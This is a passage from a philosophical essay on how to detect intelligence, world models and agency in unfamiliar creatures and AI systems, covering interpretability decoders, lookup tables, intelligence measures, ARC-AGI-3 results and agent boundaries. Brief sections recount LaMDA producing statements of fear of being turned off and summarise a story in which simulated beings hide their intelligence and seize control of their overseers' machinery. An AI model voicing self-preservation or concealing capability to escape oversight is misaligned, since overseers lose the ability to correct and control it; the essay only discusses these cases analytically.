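A well-designed decoder can still fail if it is trained to find the wrong variable. In the original Othello study, Li and colleagues trained decoders to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple linear decoders, which can only add up weighted activity, were wrong about more than 20% of squares, and the team needed a more complex decoder to get the error down to 1.7%. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the network mainly represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear decoders for this variable were right about 99% of the time.

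Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If the network represents a disc's ownership as *o*, then *o* = *c* × *t*, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Disc | Player about to move | Colour *c* | Ownership *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
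| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 |

A linear decoder that reads *o* as colour is right whenever black is about to move and wrong whenever white is. Over equal numbers of black and white turns, it does no better than chance on occupied squares, though it can still recognise empty ones. The more complex decoder could calculate colour by combining ownership with whose turn it was, *c* = *o* × *t*. It therefore did a small part of the computation itself, which was the risk raised in the objection about decoders. Anyone who had tried only linear decoders for colour might have concluded that the network did not clearly represent the board.

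The same thing can happen in a brain. Golipour and colleagues had rats run along a straight track to collect water at both ends and at a well in the middle. The rats visited the middle well, the far end, the middle well again and then the near end. Every few trials, a different middle well supplied the water. At the start of each journey, a decoder could not predict from activity in the prefrontal cortex which well the rat would visit next. But another decoder correctly identified the current arrangement of wells about 75% of the time, whether the rat was running or standing still. The signal for the arrangement stayed much the same across all four journeys, so it could not be used to distinguish one destination from the next.

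### Variables that match no human concept

In both cases, researchers eventually found a variable that they could describe in ordinary words. Pierucci and colleagues ask what would happen if there were no such words. They call an internal distinction a xeno-representation if a system uses it but people have no adequate concept for it, and they call the study of such distinctions xeno-interpretability. If *M* is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* is the part that people can interpret, the xeno-representations are whatever remains:

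*X* = *M* \ *H*

They give the hypothetical example of a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, music that avoids its expected ending, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. A person might say that all three involve a broken expectation, but the network might be tracking something more exact that includes only some broken expectations.

Existing methods would tend to miss such features. A decoder needs labelled examples, so it can find only what its designers thought to label. Researchers often count even methods that start without labels as successful only if people can name what they find. Researchers have found familiar concepts in language models, but this may be due as much to their search methods as to the models.

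Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a counting argument. A system with *N* internal states has 2^*N* possible properties, because any set of states counts as a property. Just 20 states give more than a million properties, and a large network has far too many for people to describe. But Pierucci and colleagues recognise that nearly all of these properties are arbitrary and that the network never uses them. The argument therefore shows only that xeno-representations could exist. The paper proposes a way to find them but doesn't report a confirmed case.

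They suggest looking for activity that recurs reliably in certain situations, has consistent effects when researchers alter it, and still resists a stable description. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because researchers may not have found the right description yet. A year before Nanda and colleagues' discovery, ownership in Othello-GPT might have looked like a candidate. People can also learn new concepts, so a variable may stop being alien once someone has studied it long enough.

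A variable doesn't need a name to be part of a world model, so an observer can learn something about a creature's predictions without knowing what its internal patterns mean. Suppose she finds a pattern in an unfamiliar creature and labels it 17. She records when it appears, what the creature does next and what sensory input follows. If pattern 17 is reliably followed by one input when the creature takes one action and by a different input when it takes another, she has evidence that the pattern carries information about what the actions will do. She can then replace it with pattern 18 and see whether the creature chooses as if its actions now had different effects.

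## Can a system pass without being intelligent?

An observer who replaced pattern 17 with pattern 18, and saw the creature choose accordingly, would have strong evidence that it passes the test. She could get the same evidence from a heating controller. Suppose one has three settings, and for each it stores a prediction of the room's temperature after an hour and a variance, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. Every cold morning it chooses the setting whose predicted temperature is closest to the owner's target, waits an hour, reads the thermometer and corrects its numbers.

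The owner wants 20 degrees. The controller expects the low setting to give 18 degrees and the medium setting to give 20, with a variance of 4 for medium, so it chooses medium. An hour later the thermometer reads 23. Thermometers make errors and some mornings are milder than others, so the controller gives the reading a variance of 1. The share of the error that it accepts depends on how uncertain the old estimate was compared with the reading:

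share = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The next morning, the controller predicts that medium will overshoot by 2.4 degrees and low will fall short by 2, so it switches to low. A second reading of 23 on medium would move its estimate by less than 0.3 degrees, because the estimate is now less uncertain. Engineers call this way of revising an estimate a Kalman update.

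The controller meets all three conditions. It stores an expected result for each setting, uses these numbers to predict the effect of its next action, and corrects them when the prediction fails. It also uses its predictions to choose settings. But it represents very little of its surroundings. If someone leaves a window open for a week, the controller will lower its estimates without representing the window, and it will have to learn the old numbers again when the window closes.

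### A table with an answer for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that converses as well as a person but works nothing out. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When she replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

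Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. The objection doesn't apply to every machine that people build. Engineers built the heating controller, but they didn't give it the figure of 22.4, which it calculated from its own reading.

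A complete table would be impossibly large. If a system can receive 20 different inputs at each of 100 steps, the table needs an entry for every possible sequence:

20¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁰

Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour of conversation, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. He argues that the size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a definition. If "intelligent" meant "able to respond sensibly to anything", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction in terms, but he has described one without contradicting himself.

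This reply works against anyone who defines intelligence by a behavioural test, but it matters less to an observer who only wants evidence of intelligence. If a creature responds well over long and varied sequences, she can rule out a complete table of responses because it wouldn't fit inside the creature, and infer that at least some of the responses come from something more compact. She can't infer this after a short experiment, because a table for 20 inputs and five steps needs only 3.2 million entries, which would fit easily on a phone. Block adds that programmers could save space by merging conversations with the same opening, restricting the vocabulary, or combining a small table with a few tricks.

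The table would meet the model condition if it covered enough goals, because an observer could then recover the transition probabilities from its choices, as she could with the machine that looks up its bets. It fails the prediction condition because the machine retrieves a response without working out what the response will do. It also fails the revision condition because its entries never change. This is hard to see from outside, since the machine looks up the whole history and so responds differently after a failure.

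Someone who could open the machine would quickly find the difference between its table and the heating controller. Changing one entry in the table would alter one response to one history, whereas changing the expected result of the medium setting could affect the controller's choice every morning. The test therefore excludes the table only if it has conditions on how a system produces its behaviour, which is the conclusion Block argued for. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, disqualifies it.

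Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered avoiding exponential growth of search to be the task of intelligence. One could try to save a behavioural definition by adding this as a requirement. Block answers that the requirement is already a condition on inner processing. It may also be too strict, since human thinking might only postpone such growth for long enough to be useful. His own requirement rules out only one way of producing behaviour, so it leaves room for intelligent Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours.

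### Prediction without a purpose

Imagine a machine that operates a sluice gate on a canal. Every hour it picks a gate position at random, predicts the resulting water level and corrects its model if the prediction is wrong. After a year its predictions are excellent, but the canal floods as often as it did in the first week because the machine doesn't use them to choose the gate position. It passes the test because it has a model, predicts what its own actions will do and revises the model after mistakes. The test doesn't require a system to act on its predictions, so the machine can pass even though it has no goal and therefore no agency.

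The machine would become an agent if it were given one more rule, such as choosing the position whose predicted level is closest to a target. It would know exactly as much as before. If intelligence is knowledge of how the world works, then the machine was already intelligent, but if intelligence is skill at achieving goals, it became slightly intelligent only when it received the rule. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concede that something without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense. They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. But anyone could observe it in a machine that displayed its predictions on a screen.

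An experimenter can distinguish the predictor from the agent by altering a prediction, since only the agent would then move the gate differently. A machine could also fall between the two. If it always picked the gate position whose effect it was least sure of, in order to improve its model, it would have the goal of making its model accurate.

### The gaming problem

AI systems that learn from human writing present a more practical difficulty, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem in an essay carried by York University's YFile (2023). They write about sentience, the capacity to feel. Researchers infer that crabs and octopuses feel pain from markers such as nursing a wound, or giving up something valuable once a harmful stimulus becomes strong enough. A system trained on human output can reproduce many markers of feeling because people often describe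 and display them, and it can do so without feeling anything or intending to deceive anyone.

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who believed that the language model LaMDA was sentient, leaked conversations in which it produced statements about a deep fear of being turned off. Such statements would be evidence of fear in a person, but LaMDA's training data contained a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. Facial expressions can be gamed too. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors, which makes a pained face when someone presses on it. The robot only has to register the pressure and convert it into an expression.

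The value of a marker depends on how often it would appear without a mind. Suppose an observer gives an unfamiliar system a 10% chance of having a mind, and that a marker appears in 90% of systems with minds and 5% of systems without. Seeing the marker raises the probability to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

If training on human output makes the marker appear in 90% of mindless systems as well, the probability that the system has a mind stays at 10%, so the marker is no longer evidence either way. Andrews and Birch point out that this problem doesn't arise with octopuses, because they haven't learned from human records which behaviour people find persuasive.

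The same training weakens some of the evidence that a system revises its beliefs. Human writing contains many admissions of error, so a system can write "I was mistaken about the lever" and then pull the lever again. Successful action is harder to fake than an admission. A person can look pained without feeling pain, but a system that imitates a good forecaster well enough to make correct forecasts in new situations is itself forecasting correctly.

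The observer still has to know which situations are new to the agent. The ARC Prize Foundation tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. Its earlier puzzles used grids of coloured squares, with a number for each colour. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours for the numbers in its reasoning, although the prompt had not explained the code. The foundation concluded that the model had probably met many such puzzles in training.

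### What current AI agents do

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test, comes close to the three conditions. It puts a player in a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to find out what each action does, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

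In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two leading AI systems. Their failures had much to do with the model and revision conditions. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan for copying the target picture. In another, it won the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken theory of what clicking did. The win made the theory seem right, and Opus never recovered on the second level, where the theory failed.

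By September the best system no longer failed in these ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored up to 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This is good behavioural evidence for all three conditions, since a player who couldn't predict the effects of actions or correct a wrong rule would waste many moves. An experimenter could strengthen the evidence by swapping the effects of two keys in Astra's notes and checking whether its next move changed to match.

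Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can keep between moves. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward notes it chose. The 99.9% came from a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, again with a special harness.

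The software harness credited in the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, lets the model keep what it has worked out, but it solves no games by itself. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would play badly too. Whether the system revises its model of the game depends partly on whether the observer counts the memory as part of the system or only the network.

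The system's corrections may not last. During a game, they are held in its notes and preserved reasoning, while the network's connection strengths do not change. If nobody passes that record on, the system begins its next attempt with the same mistaken expectations. Patel had this kind of revision within a task in mind in his exchange with Sutton.

Revision during ordinary work is less well measured. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes feeding an agent several kinds of error through the tools it uses. The agent counts as revising if it identifies the error and changes its plan instead of repeating the failed request. The paper also reviews mixed evidence on self-monitoring. Some models have internal signals of how reliable their answers are but fail to use them when choosing what to do.

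### Accepting the result or adding a requirement

A defender of the test could accept that the heating controller is intelligent to a very small degree. This fits a definition on which intelligence comes in degrees, and it avoids having to draw a line between the controller and a jumping spider. But passing would then be about as informative as learning that an object has some weight, because the observer would still want to know how intelligent the system is.

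She could instead add a requirement of breadth, of efficiency in learning, or of goals that belong to the system itself. These requirements would treat the four main cases differently:

| System | Breadth | Efficiency in learning new skills | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating controller | Very low | Very low, since it learns only three numbers | No, the owner sets the target |
| Block's table | Almost as high as that of whatever it copies | Close to zero, since the programmers stored every response | No |
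| Sluice machine that only predicts | The same as random action | Depends on whether prediction counts as a skill | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | High in unfamiliar games | Disputed |

Legg and Hutter turned breadth into a formula. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

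Suppose the heating controller earns a reward of 0.9 in one environment of 15 bits and nothing anywhere else. It scores 0.9/32,768, or about 0.00003. A crude learner that earns 0.1 in each of ten environments of 5 bits scores 10 × 0.1/32, or about 0.03, roughly a thousand times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats them.

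Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg (2011) investigates a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, but ten extra bits would reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. More seriously for Block's problem, the measure doesn't restrict how an agent works inside, so a big enough table would score almost as well as the agent it copied.

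François Chollet's measure handles the table better. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, the credit for a new skill grows with

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the knowledge it started with, and experience is what it has gained from practice. Block's table scores close to zero because its programmers supplied every answer and it never acquires a skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

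Efficiency also depends on what the scorer counts. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can try out any number of moves in its reasoning without their being counted. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests differed more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency. An observer of an unfamiliar creature would also find it hard to estimate what it knew at birth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the ARC tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle, and that Chollet's definition does not consider whether a system sets its own goals. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where players must discover the goal, the designers chose it.

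Requiring that a system's goals be its own would exclude both the controller and the sluice machine, and would agree with Barandiaran and colleagues, who require that an agent be the source of its own actions. But it is hard to say what makes a goal a system's own. Natural selection gave animals their hunger, training gives an AI agent its tendencies, and an employee may pursue a target that her manager set. The goals of a bacterium that keeps itself alive are arguably more its own than Astra's are, although nobody has shown that the bacterium corrects a model. The requirement therefore separates systems by the source of their agency rather than by their intelligence, since it would be odd to call a mathematician less intelligent because she solves only problems that other people bring her.

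### Why none of this shows experience

Rewards, numbers of moves and the origins of goals are facts about what a system does and how it came to do it, so even a perfect score on these measures would leave open whether the system feels anything. *The edge of sentience in AI* summarises Birch's view that sentience is distinct from intelligence, although intelligence helps researchers detect sentience in animals because a clever animal has more ways to show its feelings. With a system trained on human output, greater intelligence could instead make its imitation of humans more convincing.

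Andrews and Birch think that sentience may help animals make flexible decisions. If so, such decisions would be some evidence of feeling in an evolved creature, but engineers may have found other ways to make machines decide flexibly. Failing to find good evidence of feeling wouldn't show that a system feels nothing, either. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* points out that bad reasons for thinking chatbots are conscious don't show that they aren't.

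Andrews and Birch propose looking for features of a system's internal organisation that it could not acquire by imitating people. The leading theories of consciousness rest on evidence from humans, so researchers can't tell from them which features are essential to consciousness and which are peculiar to us. If sentience evolved separately in vertebrates, octopuses and insects, researchers could look for what their nervous systems have in common, and then for the same features in a machine.

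## How can the test be applied when goals, senses and timescale are unknown?

Adams and Dickinson could devalue a rat's food because they already knew where the rat ended and the cage began, how fast it moved and learned, what it could taste, and that a hungry rat wants to eat. Someone who meets an unfamiliar creature or machine has to find these things out first. She has to decide where it ends before she can list its actions, and she needs to know what it does before she can look for its goals.

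### Where does it end?

It can be hard to draw a boundary even around an animal that people can pick up. An octopus has about 500 million neurons. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) reports that about 350 million of them are in the eight arms and 45 to 50 million in the central brain, so a single arm has nearly as many neurons as the central brain. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the lobes that process vision, which suggests that much of the processing happens locally.

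An octopus's arms can also act without its brain. For up to three hours after an arm is detached, its suckers still grasp when touched. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes an experiment in which amputated arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in bitter quinine. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* reports that the number of nerve impulses in a detached arm during the first tenth of a second after stimulation predicted how the arm would move. Someone who found such an arm might mistake it for a whole animal with food preferences.

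In the living octopus, the brain selects an action and the arm supplies the details of the movement. The brain also regulates the reflex of rejecting bad food. Octopuses that had lost the upper part of the brain could no longer reject objects, unless the surgeon had spared one region of it. An observer could also make the opposite mistake of crediting the brain with everything. When researchers stimulated the brain's highest motor centres, several arms made the same movement, and the researchers could not find a way to move one particular arm.

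An observer can check a proposed boundary by giving information to one part and seeing whether another part uses it. An octopus that has learned a task with one eye can later perform it with the other, though less accurately. The observer could similarly teach one arm to reject a texture, then offer that texture to another arm. If the second arm rejected it without training, a boundary around the first arm alone would be too narrow. If it didn't, the arms might be separate learners, or what the first arm learned might take longer to transfer. Carls-Diamante uses the arms' independence to ask whether each might have its own experience, but notes growing evidence that the animal's consciousness is unified.

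Software has no physical surface to suggest where an agent's boundary might be. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that a single conversation with a language model may involve a shifting set of processors on several continents. The paper therefore defines an agent as any entity or group of entities that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals. This definition is practical if the observer can guess the goals, as with a program that books flights. With an unknown system, she can't work out the goals without first knowing the boundary, which the definition requires her to find from the goals.

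*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) cites another objection, from Barandiaran and colleagues. If a system becomes an individual only when an outside agent draws a boundary around it, then another agent must have drawn a boundary around that agent, and so on without end. They concluded that a true individual must distinguish itself from its surroundings. Even if they are right, an observer still needs a way to find the boundary that the individual draws.

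### Calculating a boundary

One approach looks for a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which the inside and the outside of a system affect each other. Imagine two pen-friends who have no other connection. Someone who had read all their letters could learn nothing more about one of them by watching the other. If *z* is what happens inside, *s* is what happens outside and *b* is what happens at the boundary, then

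p(*s*, *z* | *b*) = p(*s* | *b*) × p(*z* | *b*)

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes a program that searches recorded data for such boundaries. At each moment it labels every element as part of an object, its boundary or its environment, and it favours labellings that allow a simple account of how everything changes. Because the labels can change, the program can follow something that moves or replaces its material. Given a simulated burning fuse, it usually labelled the flame as the object and followed it along the fuse.

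The program can also find several boundaries in the same data. One example is a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that passes a knock from one end to the other. The most common solution treated the swinging balls on either side as the object and the balls at rest as the environment. The next most common treated the balls at rest as the boundary, a ball swinging on one side as the object, and a ball swinging on the other side as the environment. Both match ways people see the toy. As Beck and Ramstead stress, a Markov blanket shows only that one can divide a system in two there. The method also finds things that are not agents, such as flames, so an observer would still have to find out which things are agents.

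Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts from the observation that parts of living things are much rarer on their own than together. Anyone who finds an octopus arm should think it more likely that the rest of an octopus is nearby. Biehl defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes the other parts more probable. For a given way of dividing the pattern, one calculates

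integration = log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

If each half of a pattern occurs 10% of the time, the two would occur together 1% of the time by chance. If they actually occur together 8% of the time, which is eight times as often, the integration is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. One then repeats the calculation for every possible way of dividing the pattern and keeps the lowest result. A pattern made up of a flame and an unrelated cloud scores zero, because the two occur together only as often as expected by chance, which gives log₂ 1.

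Biehl applies the measure to whole histories because methods that look for objects one moment at a time lose track of which is which when two objects collide. The drawback is the amount of calculation. A pattern of ten elements can be divided in 115,975 ways and one of twenty in about 50 trillion, so large systems would require drastic approximations. Soap bubbles also qualify as entities. Biehl defines action and perception for entities, but does not define the pursuit of goals.

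Methods designed to find agents can also draw an agent's boundary in the wrong place. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a person and a robot with the same goal, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They also analysed a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they will be. The procedure found two agents when the system was described with detailed variables, but the system can also be described accurately, with fewer variables, as one agent. The number of agents can differ because agency depends on the observer's frame, which here includes the choice of variables.

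### How far does it reach?

Even with the right boundary, an observer can look at the wrong scale of space or time. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) describes a system's scale by its "cognitive light cone", the most distant events in space and time that it can measure and try to affect. Levin suggests that a tick senses and acts only on what is right beside it, with little memory or foresight. A dog remembers a good deal, but it can't care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans remember for up to about a century, plan decades ahead and sometimes try to affect the whole planet. These examples are rough illustrations rather than measurements.

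An observer could estimate how far a creature's cone extends by disturbing things at increasing distances, or by giving signs of events further and further ahead, and noting the point at which it stops responding. She will tend to underestimate the cone, because a creature may detect a distant event and have no reason to respond. Levin acknowledges that finding the goals of a novel or alien system takes difficult experimental work. Without knowing those goals, the observer can't be sure which disturbances matter to the creature.

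Several cones can overlap in one body. When experimenters displace a tadpole's eyes and jaws, the parts move along unusual paths and usually stop once they have formed a fairly normal frog's face. The cells reach this target together, so someone who studied them one at a time would miss it. Fixed feedback could also produce this result, so it doesn't show that the tissue revises a model.

An agent's scale can change during its lifetime. Levin argues that cells normally work together to maintain organs for decades, often longer than the cells live. Cancer cells lose contact with the electrical signals that coordinate this work and begin to treat the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Researchers have made normal pigment cells in tadpoles spread like cancer by changing the voltage of certain other cells, without altering any genes. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* proposes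 that the channels connecting neighbouring cells help set the borders of a self, which would grow or shrink as the channels open or close. If so, a boundary drawn correctly around an agent at the start of an experiment could be wrong by the end.

### When the observer and the system run at different speeds

*That Alien Message*, a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes two civilisations that think at very different speeds. Stars around the Earth begin to change in brightness, one every second, and stop after about a month and a half. Ten years later the changes happen again. Scientists work out that each series of changes is a picture, and that successive pictures show objects moving in a space with five dimensions. After thousands of years, people realise that creatures in the pictures are trying to teach them the word for "rock".

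In the story, our universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer. People learn to reply, talk their way onto the aliens' network and take control of machinery in the aliens' world. This takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything. If the aliens' days are as long as ours, one of their seconds lasts about 1,900 human years, and the ten-year gap between pictures lasts about five thousandths of a second for them.

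The story is fiction, but it illustrates a real problem: either side could miss the other's intelligence by watching at the wrong timescale. A human experimenter who surprised the aliens and waited fifty years for a reaction would conclude that they were inert. An alien who checked on the humans once a second would miss all the predictions and corrections they made between checks, so the humans would seem to have been programmed with the answer from the start. Yudkowsky's humans also hide their intelligence, so the aliens could have reached the wrong conclusion even with faster instruments.

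An observer can partly deal with an unknown timescale by repeating her recordings at widely spaced speeds. She could cover the range from a thousandth of a second to a century, a ratio of about three trillion to one, in 13 steps, each about ten times as long as the last. The fast recordings are easy to make, but at the slow end she would need many centuries to see a creature fail and adjust several times. A system that adjusts too slowly for any institution to observe will look like an inanimate part of the landscape.

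### What can it sense?

An observer who doesn't know what a creature can sense can vary everything she knows how to vary, record what it does afterwards, and look for any connection. For example, she could toss a coin every minute to decide whether to turn on a magnetic field, then note whether the creature turns left or right. She needs the coin because if she turned on the field when she felt like it, she might do so more often at dawn, and a creature that turns left at dawn would seem to sense magnetism.

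The strength of the connection between an earlier event *E* and a later action *A* is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing *E* reduces uncertainty about *A*:

MI(*E*; *A*) = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *E*)

If the creature turns left 70% of the time with the field on and 50% of the time with it off, the mutual information is 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03 bits. This measure detects any dependence between the field and the creature's turns, so the observer doesn't have to guess in advance whether the creature will approach the field, avoid it or respond in some other way.

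False alarms usually come from searching too widely. An observer who considers 100 kinds of event, ten delays and ten kinds of action has 10,000 possible connections to check. If she accepts results that chance would produce one time in 20, she should expect to find about 500 connections even when watching a rock jostled at random. Repeating the experiment and keeping only the connections that reappear would leave about 25, and a second repeat would leave one or two.

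She also has to check that the creature's apparent actions are its own. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns that an observer can mistake an outside schedule for choice. For example, a lamp controlled by a timer in another building might seem to choose when to switch on and off. The paper measures a system's capacity to change what happens around it through its available actions. Four actions that reliably lead to four different results give a capacity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while a system that can do only one thing has a capacity of zero, even if it is constantly active. The paper also runs the same analysis on cases designed to contain no agency, to expose false positives. Such checks are necessary because, as Biehl and Virgo observe, even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing its environment.

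A positive result gives the experimenter a signal she can use in experiments on prediction and revision. It doesn't by itself show intelligence, since a weathervane's movements also depend on the wind. A negative result means little. With only 20 trials of each kind, she would miss a difference as large as the one in the magnetic field example about three times out of four. The creature might also respond after a delay she didn't check, or to a chemical she never thought of releasing.

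The creature might also respond only to combinations of events. Suppose it turns left when exactly one of a light and a sound is on, and right when both or neither are on. If she switches each on at random, the creature turns left half the time whether or not the light is on, so she can't predict its turns from the light alone, or from the sound alone. She can find the connection only by considering the two together, and with 100 kinds of event there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to consider.

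Finally, a creature may notice a change but have no use for the information or be unable to act on it. Kenton and colleagues count the mouse's failure to adapt against it only if it is aware of the new ice, but an experimenter who doesn't know the creature's senses can't check this. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* gives the related case of a brain whose body can't carry out the actions it intends. The brain still has the capacity for agency, although no behaviour reveals it.

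### What does it want?

An experimenter would have to infer an unknown creature's goals from its behaviour before she could devalue anything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine those goals if the creature might make mistakes.

They describe an agent as a combination of a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into a policy π:

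*p*(*R*) = π

The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors as well as its good sense. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so she can predict what the agent will do in every situation. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

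Suppose a creature comes to two pools every morning and always bathes in the colder one. At least three explanations fit:

| What it wants | How it chooses | Where it bathes |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water | Picks the pool it values most | Colder pool |
| Warm water | Picks the pool it values least | Colder pool |
| Nothing | Goes to the colder pool regardless of value | Colder pool |

The creature in the first row is wise, and the one in the second is consistently mistaken. Adding a third pool or swapping the water wouldn't distinguish them, because both would always choose the coldest pool. If the sign of every value and the rule for choosing are both reversed, the behaviour stays the same. An ordinary mistake is easier to discover. If the creature wanted warmth but wrongly believed that the pool under the trees was warm, swapping the water would reveal that it was choosing by location.

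The observer cannot rule out the odd explanations by calling them too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program. The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original because it needs only two extra minus signs. Some empty explanations are simpler than any sensible one. For example, the observer could say that the agent is perfectly rational and that its only goal is to do exactly what it does. A program for this explanation needs the policy and a few more instructions.

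A sensible account of a person has to contain more. Experimenters have found that reading out the last digits of a social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate what people want from this bias, an account must specify how strong the bias is for each type of good. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, an empty explanation 10,050 and a sensible one 10,500. An observer who halves her confidence for each extra bit would consider the empty explanation 2^450 times as probable as the sensible one.

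Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the result depends on the programming language, and it assumes one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex, and they support this with examples and the long failure to find a simple method. The first theorem needs neither the assumption about the language nor the conjecture.

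People infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable choice. An observer can apply these assumptions to a strange creature, but she has no evidence that they hold for it. The creature may not even have a preferred outcome. Kagan and colleagues mention artificial agents that try to keep the widest possible range of actions and states open to them. Such agents can perform as well as ones that maximise a reward, but their behaviour varies much more.

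This uncertainty about goals is a smaller problem for the test than it seems. The creature that wants cold and the one that wants warmth must both be able to tell which pool is coldest to bathe in it every time. The observer can therefore learn which distinctions affect a creature's choices without knowing whether it enjoys the result. The third creature is harder to assess, because it might follow a fixed rule without predicting anything. To find out, the observer would have to look inside it, as with the machine that looks up its bets.

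### Recognising a machine without knowing what it is for

In 2008 Yudkowsky considered a case in which the observer doesn't know the goal. Someone lands on an alien planet and finds a gleaming metal machine, with large currents flowing through its superconducting cables and dozens of gears turning smoothly together. It seems obvious that an intelligence made it, even though Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as the ability to hit a small target among a great many possibilities, and the visitor doesn't know the target.

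Yudkowsky answers that many different goals create the same smaller problems. Almost any lasting purpose benefits from parts that keep their shape, so hard metal is useful. Gears carry force from where a machine generates it to where it is needed, whatever the force does there. Most shapes would jam or fly apart if used as gears, so the visitor can recognise that a set that meshes is one of the few arrangements that work, even without knowing what the force is for.

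This works only if the visitor assumes, perhaps without realising it, that the aliens' goals are fairly stable. If they make cheesecakes repeatedly in many places, she can conclude that they like cheesecake. If their goals changed completely at every moment, nothing they built would stay useful, and their products would look no different from dust or rain.

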